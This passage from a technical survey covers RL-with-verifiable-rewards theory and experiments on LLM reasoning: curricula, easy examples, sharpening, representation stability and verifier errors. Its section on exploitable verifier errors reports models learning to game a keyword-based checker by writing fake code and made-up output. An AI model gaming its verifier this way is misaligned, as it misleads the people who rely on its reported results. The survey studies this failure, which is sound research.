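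The main theorems cover mixtures in which each length is R times the previous one. If R grows with the number of states, the wait between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next is proportional to about d^(C−1). If R stays bounded, the wait is at most proportional to about

d^(CR/(C+R) − 1).

With C = 4 and R = 2, the exponent falls from 3 to 1/3. In both cases, the model masters a length soon after its first visible progress, so a long wait looks like a plateau followed by a sudden jump. Training on long problems alone is harder still, because the initial gradient shrinks exponentially with length. Fine-tuning on worked solutions avoids this problem by giving feedback at every step.

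Huang and colleagues tested the predictions on a cycle of 96 states. When trained on a single length, the model learned 5-step problems but not 15-step or 45-step problems. When trained on a mixture of all three, it improved on each length in turn, from shortest to longest. In a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, success on the longer problems stayed near zero throughout the run, so the experiment showed the predicted plateau but not the jump.

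They also trained language models to multiply whole numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct quickly learned to multiply numbers of three or four digits, but its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps of training on five-digit numbers alone. When the training mixture contained closely spaced lengths, models learned them in order of difficulty. When the gaps between lengths were wide, accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the comparison is fair because both mixtures went up to nine digits. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the widely spaced mixture went up to 18 digits and the other only to ten, so the harder problems could also explain the difference.

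The simplification most likely to matter is the assumption that long problems differ from short ones only in length. Huang and colleagues point out that hard problems may also require rare skills or a search for the right approach, and that practice on easy problems might not teach either.

### How many easy examples are enough?

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) also proves that training needs easy examples, for a task in which the model follows a path. The prompt lists, in arbitrary order, the connections of two separate chains of n points each, and names a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every version of this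 task in a single step.

The analysis covers a one-layer transformer with linear attention, which omits the usual softmax over attention scores. Training changes only the attention weights and follows the exact gradient in continuous time. At the start, the model is slightly more likely to move forward along a chain than backward, but it often jumps to the other chain.

Reward alone does not determine how the model should solve the task, because a model that wanders back and forth along the correct chain can succeed almost every time if it rarely leaves that chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a model trained by gradient methods learns the efficient solution, which is to always move forward, provided that some examples start near the end.

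Long jumps explain why these examples matter. After a jump that changes the distance to the end by at least two points, the model is equally likely to reach either end because the task is symmetric. Suppose each step moves forward with probability 0.8 and otherwise makes such a jump. Starting k steps from the end, the model succeeds with probability (1 + 0.8^k)/2. For k = 3 this is 75.6%, and raising the probability of a forward step from 0.8 to 0.81 increases it to 76.6%. For k = 50, the same change increases it only from 50.0007% to 50.0013%, so training gets almost no signal.

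The share of easy examples, c, is the probability that a training example starts within some fixed distance of the end. If c is positive, the model learns to move forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every step, after a training time of at most order

n² / (c · ε²).

The share has no required minimum, but halving it doubles this bound. The learned method also works from starting points further from the end than any in training. If every training example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

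The positive theorem requires training examples to be either very easy or very hard, so it does not cover a uniform mixture of starting points. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition comes from their proof technique. Their experiments did use uniform mixtures. Models solved systems of arithmetic equations and were scored on their accuracy at the hardest level.

| Levels in the training data | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tested on level 15 | Model pretrained on easier equations, tested on level 20 |
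|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| All levels | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Easier levels only (up to 10 or 17) | 91.6% | 78.7% |

Easy examples helped even in a separate comparison that held constant the number of difficulty levels and the share of problems at the hardest level. But the models trained only on hard problems still solved about half of them, so these runs did not test the case where learning is practically impossible. Training only on very easy problems failed, whereas the theorem allows every example to be easy. This difference points to the theory's most important simplification, which is that every problem requires the same kind of step and the model already favours the correct one.

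### When the easy route is a longer answer

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) considers a mixture of short and long solutions to the same problem. The task is to find the parity of d bits, which is their product when each bit is written as +1 or −1. A fraction p of the pretraining examples show the running product after each bit, and the rest give only the answer.

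The model learns the long solutions quickly through next-token prediction, because each step multiplies just two numbers. Learning to answer directly seems to require an impractical number of examples when d is large. After pretraining, the model therefore writes a long, correct solution with probability p and otherwise guesses, with a 50% chance of being right.

Greedy decoding is no more accurate than chance if p is below 1/3. A long solution starts with the first bit, and half of the short answers happen to equal that bit. After the first bit, continuing therefore has weight p and stopping has weight (1 − p)/2, so greedy decoding continues only if p is greater than 1/3.

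The theorem about reinforcement learning concerns STaR, a method that repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own correct responses. Suppose p is 5% and the model writes 1,000 responses. About 50 are long and correct, and about 475 of the 950 short ones are correct by luck. After the model trains on these 525 responses, the share of long ones is 50/525, or 9.5%. In general, the new share is

2p / (1 + p),

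so the odds of a long response double in each round.

| Round | Share of long responses | Accuracy when sampling | Accuracy with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 54.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 58.7% | 50% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 64.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 100% |

By this formula, a share of one in a million would take 19 rounds to pass 1/3. The odds double each round because a guess has a 50% chance of being correct. If a guess succeeded with probability q, the odds would grow by a factor of 1/q each round, so a task with many possible answers would need fewer rounds.

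Tsilivis and colleagues prove these results for a model that has a separate linear predictor for each position in the response. The predictors' features include products of pairs of bits. Pretraining and reinforcement learning together take a number of gradient steps polynomial in d and 1/p. The theorem's reward checks the whole chain of thought, whereas an outcome verifier would check only the answer.

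Experiments with transformers showed the same threshold near 1/3 and the same growth in response length. With 50 bits and p = 0.25, greedy decoding still did no better than chance after more than 10 million pretraining examples. GRPO with a reward for the final answer then quickly raised accuracy to 100%. GRPO could fail if it started too early, because responses became longer before the model had learned to write them correctly. STaR with an answer-only reward was also unstable at high sampling temperatures.

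Tsilivis and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on a version of GSM8K that kept the chain of thought in only 5% of examples. When trained further with GRPO, the model soon matched and then exceeded the accuracy of one fine-tuned on all the chains of thought. Its later responses no longer resembled the fine-tuning data, and the researchers suggest that it was drawing on its original pretraining.

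The parity result is a clear case of sharpening. The pretrained model already wrote correct long solutions in a share p of its samples, so the jump in greedy accuracy from chance to perfect does not reflect a new ability. The most important assumption is therefore that complete, correct solutions appear in the training text. In the hardest multiplication experiment, with seven-digit numbers and long solutions in 10% of the data, the model never learned the long format during pretraining, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify.

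### Building a solution step by step

The other theorems use an explicit curriculum. *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) represents reasoning as a path through a tree. At each of k steps, the model chooses one of about d positions and combines its value with the running result. One example is finding the parity of k secret bits among d. The model is a transformer whose feed-forward layers already perform each operation, so training only has to adjust the attention to select the right positions.

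With a reward for the final answer alone, a wrong path still gives the right parity half of the time. Choosing the right first position raises the expected reward by only about 1/d^(k+1), and detecting a difference of size δ takes about 1/δ² samples. Direct training therefore needs at least about

d^(2k+2)

samples. One curriculum starts with the first step and adds one more at each stage. Another starts with a nearly complete solution as a hint and gradually removes it. With either, the difference to detect at each stage is about 1/d, and the total is at most about (k + 1) · d² samples. For d = 8 and k = 3, the two formulas give about 17 million and 256. In a simulation with these values, direct training converged after 1,600,076 samples and both curricula after 76.

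The theorem compares a single gradient step of direct training with k + 1 steps of the curriculum, so it does not show that ordinary reinforcement learning needs so many samples. The curriculum also gets extra information from a verifier that checks the result at each intermediate depth. This advantage, which the composition theorems also rely on, is probably the most important one outside the theorem's setting.

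On real tasks the gains were much smaller. Bu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle), MATH and Blocksworld. Average pass@1 rose from 4.7% with GRPO to 6.4% with a curriculum that increased the number of steps, and to 5.7% with one that removed hints. Average pass@256 rose from 50.1% to 52.3% and 52.1%, respectively. On MATH, removing hints lowered pass@1 from 7.0% to 4.3%, so a curriculum can also make results worse.

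*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (Parashar et al., 2026) also proves that training in suitable stages can reduce the total number of samples needed. In the paper's experiments, easy tasks were important at first but had to become less frequent later to prevent overfitting. The models of implicit curricula leave out this risk because they assume that practice on easy problems improves exactly the skill that hard ones need.

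### Learning to backtrack

Searching for a solution is more complex than following a known procedure. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that explores a hidden tree in which each node has either k branches or none. The transformer can move down a branch or back up, and it sees only the nodes it visits. It earns a reward for reaching a goal at the end of one branch. Repeating a move at the same node ends the attempt.

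The transformer has two attention heads, which look up different parts of its history. One finds the branches already tried at the current node and makes the transformer less likely to choose them again. The other detects dead ends and makes the transformer go back up the tree. Together they carry out depth-first search, which explores each branch fully before trying the next.

Training starts with trees of depth 1, where the model learns to leave a dead end and try another branch. It never has to leave an intermediate node after all the branches below it have failed, so on a deeper tree it can find the goal only if it happens to pick the right branch at every level but the last. Its success rate at depth l is at most of order 1/k^(l−1), which is about 4% for k = 3 and l = 4, ignoring the constant.

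A second stage of training, on trees of depth 2, teaches the missing move. Yang and colleagues freeze most of the weights and train only those that discourage repeated moves. They prove that the model then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on trees of any depth up to a limit set in advance.

Simulations on trees with three branches per node and a depth of up to 4 broadly agreed with the theory, although the researchers also trained some of the weights that are held fixed in the proof. When some branches were more likely to contain the goal, the model learned to try those branches first if it was trained with a reward that shrank with each move.

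The theorem does not show that a curriculum is necessary, because it gives no lower bound for training directly on deep trees. Its most important simplification is that the environment labels every dead end, whereas a model searching for a mathematical proof would also have to learn when to abandon an approach.

### Rewards that reveal one difficulty at a time

In *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, Nishikawa and Suzuki (2026) assume that each part of the reward becomes visible only after the model has resolved the earlier ones. A proof might first require the right theorem, then a way to apply it, and then the correct algebra. The weight of the i-th part is proportional to 1/i^γ, with γ > 1.

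Suppose one in eight of the responses that resolve each difficulty also resolves the next, and one in eight of all responses resolves the first. Then about one random response in a billion resolves the first ten difficulties. A model that samples from the best region found so far needs only about eight attempts to resolve each new difficulty. The model's progress therefore acts as a curriculum, even though the prompts arrive at random.

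The algorithm fits a transformer to predict the reward of partial responses. It then uses the predictions to reweight the base model's distribution, as in the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, and samples again. With n reward queries, a fixed number of prompts and a weak KL penalty, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most of order

n^(−(γ−1)/(2γ+1)),

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do much better. If the responses always come from the base model, the shortfall can decrease no faster than (log n)^(−(γ−1)). For γ = 2, halving the shortfall takes about 32 times as many queries with the adaptive method. With fixed sampling, it requires roughly squaring the number of queries.

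Nishikawa and Suzuki report no experiments, and they assume that the algorithm finds the best-fitting transformer in every round and samples exactly from the reweighted distribution. Their result therefore explains why collecting data from an improving model helps, but does not show whether gradient training would succeed. It also depends on noisy partial credit for unfinished responses, which an outcome verifier does not give.

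### Where the theorems agree and differ

In all six models, the signal from hard problems alone is weak or absent at first, and something easier has to supply one.

| Theory | What makes hard problems learnable | What the model can do at the start | Feedback during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Shorter problems in the mixture | Apply any single transition | Final answer |
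| Ran-Milo and colleagues | Starting points near the end | Move forward slightly more often than backward | Final answer |
| Tsilivis and colleagues | Rare long solutions in pretraining | Write a long solution with probability p | Whole chain of thought |
| Bu and colleagues | Fewer steps, or hints | Perform each operation, but choose positions at random | Answer at each stage |
| Yang and colleagues | Shallow trees | Move at random | Reaching the goal, with labelled dead ends |
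| Nishikawa and Suzuki | Reward for early progress | Sample responses at random | Average reward of partial responses |

The first two theoretical results seem to conflict on gaps in difficulty. Huang and colleagues find that large gaps cause long plateaus, while the theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues holds with only very easy and very hard examples. This may be because examples are easy for different reasons in the two tasks. In the chain task, every prompt lists both complete chains, so even an easy example requires the model to find the right connection among all the others. In the group task, a short problem also has a shorter prompt, so the model can master it without learning to ignore many distractions. An easy problem may therefore prepare a model better if it has a short solution but as much irrelevant information as a hard one.

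In experiments by Motwani and colleagues, training on a random mixture of chained word problems made the model worse, even though the mixture had no large gaps in difficulty. Neither theory explains this result. In both, the model follows the exact gradient and improves a single skill that all problems share, so training cannot make it worse.

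## Do the assumptions hold for real language models?

The theorems assume that the base model already samples good responses (coverage), and most of them assume that the verifier makes no errors. Some also assume that training leaves the model's features unchanged. Experiments support the need for coverage, and they suggest that features change little in short training runs. However, some verifier errors can ruin training. There is also less evidence that the distance between hidden states can be used to detect new reasoning.

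### Does the starting success rate predict the gain?

Clay and colleagues tested four models on their film-quotation task, each in its original form and after fine-tuning on the quotation. Each table entry gives the success rate before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Original model | Fine-tuned on the quotation first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% → 99.9% | 28.8% → 99.6% |
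| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.0% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 8.0% → 92.5% |

The largest original model learned nothing and the smallest learned well after fine-tuning, so size doesn't explain these results. Clay and colleagues call the original Qwen3-1.7B a complete failure, although its success rate rose about twentyfold.

Their AIME experiment shows that a similar starting rate can lead to a very different result. The problem is to count the pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). These factors are zero for 67 and 51 pairs respectively, and both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% afterwards. At 3.9%, a group of eight rollouts contains a success 27% of the time, so too few successes can't fully explain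 why the run stalled.

A denser reward raised the final success rate to 92.2%. A 32-billion-parameter model graded each response, giving partial credit for five milestones, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the duplicate solution. The milestones were worth 0.6 in total, and the correct answer earned 1. This reward contained much more information than an outcome verifier's, because the researchers built it from the known solution to this one problem.

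Partial credit did not always lead to the correct answer. A model fine-tuned to avoid the correct answer, 117, raised its average reward to about 0.6 but never gave that answer. A response could earn 0.6 by reaching every milestone or by giving the near miss 118.

For the quotation, the denser reward measured how many characters would have to change to produce the exact text. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's final rate from 10.0% to 48.8%, but Qwen3-8B still learned nothing. A response that omits only the last word of the quotation earns 0.94, so adding that word raises the reward only slightly.

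### Single steps and complete solutions

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements of the base model. Full-solution support is pass@k at the largest k the compute budget allows. Primitive coverage is the model's success rate on the hardest single step when the prompt gives the current state and names the operation.

Qu tested them on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem combined two to four operations, including at least one of each kind. Qu fine-tuned three small models in different ways, then trained them all with GRPO. Each table entry gives pass@1 before and after GRPO.

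| Fine-tuning before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined problems | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined problems | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
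| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Full-solution support correctly predicted whether a model would improve in 17 of 18 cases. All nine models that solved at least one test problem in 64 attempts per problem improved, and eight of the nine that solved none did not. The exception was Gemma after separate training on F and G. It had failed every test problem but had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, so support must be measured on the training problems.

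The measurement was less useful for predicting the size of the gain. A model that started at 0.5% gained 39 percentage points, one at 19.2% gained 68, and one at 75.1% gained 24.

Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage improves predictions. Two models performed each operation almost perfectly but never combined them, and GRPO didn't help. Models that had seen G only in combined problems almost always failed to perform G alone, yet some used it successfully within longer solutions. Knowing both operations did, however, make fine-tuning more effective, since the same 100 combined problems produced successes only in models that had already practised both.

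These results don't contradict the theorems about implicit curricula. Those theorems rely on short problems for early successes, and even Qu's shortest problems required combining two operations.

### Do features stay fixed during training?

Foster and colleagues' linear softmax theory assumes that training changes only the weights on fixed features. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, tested a related property by approximating each trained model as

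scores ≈ starting scores + (gradient at the start) · (change in parameters).

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the KL divergence between the trained model's next-token probabilities and the approximation's was between 0.04 and 0.125. For two models trained by supervised fine-tuning, it was 12.7 and 17.9.

The approximation is a linear softmax policy at every token, as the multi-turn version of SpannerSampling requires. But its features are gradients with respect to every parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters has 1.5 billion features. If the data requirement grows with d², where d is the number of features, it would exceed 10¹⁸ unless training uses far fewer directions in practice. Small errors in the approximation also add up across tokens, so a divergence of 0.05 per token becomes 50 over 1,000 tokens.

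Direct measurements of hidden states also show little change. *PRISM* compared models before and after reinforcement learning using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another and equals 1 when the arrangements match. The score was above 0.998 for all three 8-billion-parameter models tested. But the inputs were general text and mathematics prompts, so the test could have missed changes that appear only when a model writes a solution.

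The last layers matter most for the linear theory, and they may also change the most. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that the largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27. The researchers also added to layer 27 of the base model fixed directions for the features that training had strengthened. This raised accuracy on answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so these directions mostly affected how the model presented its answers.

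The approximation began to fail during long training on hard problems. Training a 3-billion-parameter model for 512 steps on hard MATH problems raised its pass@128 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, from 68.8% to 69.9%, whereas training on easy problems lowered it to 66.4%. When Nguyen and colleagues extended the training on hard problems to 2,048 steps, the model forgot some easy problems but solved more of the problems on which the base model had scored zero. The assumption of fixed features may therefore be least accurate when training adds new abilities.

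### Does distance between hidden states reflect different reasoning?

RepExp also needs hidden states to differ when the reasoning differs. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, tested this by sampling 512 Qwen3-8B responses to each of 204 Game of 24 problems. Their score was the probability that two responses with different solutions are further apart than two with the same solution, so chance is 0.5. Representations of whole responses scored 0.58 on average, and representations of the final answers scored 0.94.

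The final answer in Game of 24 is an arithmetic expression, so it shows how the problem was solved. In most mathematics problems, an algebraic solution and a counting argument end in the same number, so the answer shows much less about the method. Fang and colleagues also used the layer that separated solutions best, whereas RepExp uses the last layer. RepExp still helped strong models find correct answers in Game of 24, so selection can work without separating every method.

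One likely problem is that hidden states reflect wording as well as reasoning. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the same logical arguments on different topics and in different languages. Hidden states clustered mainly by topic, while the changes in them from one step to the next followed the logical structure. Shuffling the steps destroyed the similarity between these changes but not between the hidden states themselves. RepExp averages hidden states over all tokens, so it may discard much of the information about logical structure.

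*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared text-based and embedding-based distances with human judgements of 80 pairs of correct solutions. Small changes in wording or notation could move two versions of the same approach further apart than two different approaches. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) found a related problem, with most distances between embeddings of complete solutions falling between 0 and 0.04.

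Rewarding such distances during training did not reliably preserve a variety of approaches. Lee and colleagues used a language model to count the different approaches among 16 correct solutions, and its judgements agreed with human labels 85% of the time.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Reward for embedding distance | 1.85 | 1.51 |
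| Reward for varied text | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Reward for varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Rewarding the number of approaches directly also failed. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to produce solutions that counted as different under the judge used in training, but a separate judge found fewer approaches than after plain GRPO.

The text and equation rewards come from *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025), which reports that both measures agree with differences between last-layer hidden states. The paper presents this as evidence that the measures reflect reasoning. Given the later results, the agreement could equally mean that hidden states reflect wording. None of these studies counted how many approaches remain after training with RepExp.

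### What random verifier errors do

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that when programs that compare answers with a key make errors, they usually reject correct answers in an unexpected format. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of correct responses and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Unit tests also miss errors. For 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, an automated search found a known-wrong fix that passed the tests.

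Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates into one number:

J = (share of correct responses accepted) − (share of wrong responses accepted).

J is 0.90 for that rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model. If a checker's errors are random, a correct response earns J more reward on average than a wrong one. In a simplified model of GRPO, accuracy therefore rises if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and falls if J is negative. Wen and colleagues' condition for favouring sound reasoning has the same form, but it compares sound with unsound reasoning instead of correct with wrong responses.

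Random verifier errors weaken a KL-regularised objective without reversing it. The exact solution multiplies the odds of success by exp(J/β), compared with exp(1/β) for a perfect verifier. At β = 0.2 and J = 0.7, a success rate of 1% rises to 25%, compared with 60% for a perfect verifier.

Experiments on programming tasks supported the prediction that the sign of J determines whether training succeeds. But Gupta and Joshi describe a case the theory doesn't explain. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B, however, reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% flipped, compared with 75.9% with none flipped.

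Proofs that rely on finding one correct response are more sensitive to verifier errors. Suppose a base model is right 1% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 1% of wrong ones. J, the difference between these two acceptance rates, is 0.89, but more than half of the accepted responses are wrong. More sampling doesn't change this share, and repeating the check doesn't help if the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work showing that false positives limit how often resampling until a response passes can succeed, however much computation is used.

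False positives from the verifier accumulate when an algorithm builds on accepted states, as AutoLearn.RL does. If the model solves each block half the time and the verifier accepts 2% of wrong states, about 2% of accepted states are wrong, and only 37% of 50-block solutions are correct in every block. False negatives increase the number of attempts but do not introduce wrong states.

False negatives do more damage in AutoTune.RL, which searches for solutions to problems that its models seem to fail. Suppose the models are wrong on 1% of problems, and the verifier always rejects the correct answer to another 10%. Then about 91% of the apparent failures are problems the models already solve. Realizability also fails, because the verifier rejects some answers even from a model that answers every problem correctly.

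### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A verifier that consistently rewards certain wrong responses is more dangerous than one that makes random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that accepted every response containing a chosen word. Accuracy reached 85.6% with a perfect verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". Models could begin with "Certainly" and still do the calculation, but with "python" they wrote imitation code and made up its output.

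The initial error rate did not predict this damage, because training made the rewarded word more common. Once every response contains the word, the verifier accepts everything, so J is zero and learning stops. In the same experiments, systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models could learn to avoid the rejected format.

A false positive causes this kind of damage only if the model learns to produce it repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete programming tests inflated training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

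### Why random rewards sometimes help

A reward unrelated to correctness has J = 0, so Rad and colleagues' theory predicts no systematic improvement. Yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points in one experiment, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

One proposed explanation for these gains is clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the usual clipping rule allows larger absolute increases in probability for tokens that are already likely, so it may reinforce what the model already tends to do. Another explanation is that the test problems were in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains to memorised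 answers. It reports that performance improved only marginally on LiveMathBench, and that accuracy improved on the same questions whether rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

Clay and colleagues found that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was trained on 100 mathematics prompts, but not when it was trained on 10,000 varied ones. Training a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 86% to about 32%.

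These gains don't disprove the theorems, because the exact gradient of a random reward is zero and the proofs leave out clipping and memorised test problems. But they weaken some of the experimental evidence, since a higher MATH-500 score doesn't necessarily mean that a model learned from the verifier. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models.

### Can one model replace a vote?

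The guarantees for AutoTune and AutoLearn cover a vote among many models, but most users want a single model. The closest evidence for that case comes from training a model on the majority answer among its own samples. At the start of one experiment, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because when the majority was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and correctly received no reward.

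Training with rewards based only on the model's own output can help at first and fail later. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2%, though memorised problems may have contributed. With larger training sets, every such reward eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in 260 steps.

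A vote among AutoTune's models should be a better teacher, because the theorem bounds its error. The vote also stays fixed while the new model learns from it. In Lee, Cai and colleagues' multiplication experiment, labels that several models agreed on were good enough for further training.

A single model may still be unable to learn the result of the majority vote. A program could supply a chain of thought by copying the reasoning of a model that voted for the winning answer, but different models may reason differently, and the class may contain no single model that can reproduce the mixture. An external check could prevent some errors from spreading. In one study, rewarding majority answers only after a formal proof check gave an average score of 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when training used the correct answers.

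### The assumptions compared

| Assumption | Results that need it | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model samples complete correct responses often enough | Best-of-N, SpannerSampling, AutoTune.RL | Models with no observed successes almost never improved | Similar starting rates led to very different gains |
| The base model can solve short parts of a problem | AutoLearn.RL, implicit curricula | Practice on single operations made training on combinations more effective | Mastering single operations was not enough for two of three models |
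| Features stay nearly fixed | XPO and SpannerSampling for linear softmax policies | A linear approximation fits models trained by reinforcement learning closely | The fit worsens in long training on hard problems, and the approximation has billions of features |
| Distance between hidden states reflects different reasoning | The case for RepExp as exploration of new reasoning | RepExp helps strong models find correct answers | Distances often follow topic and wording |
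| The model class contains a perfect solver (realizability) | AutoTune, AutoLearn | Small models reached almost 100% on simple synthetic tasks | No model can satisfy a verifier that rejects some correct answers |
| The verifier is always right | Best-of-N with an outcome verifier, AutoTune.RL, AutoLearn.RL | Some rule-based checkers almost never accept wrong answers, and random errors mostly slow training | Errors that a model can exploit cause plateaus or collapse |
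| One model can replace a vote | Practical use of AutoTune and AutoLearn | Labels on which several models agreed supported further training | Long training on a model's own majority answers collapsed |
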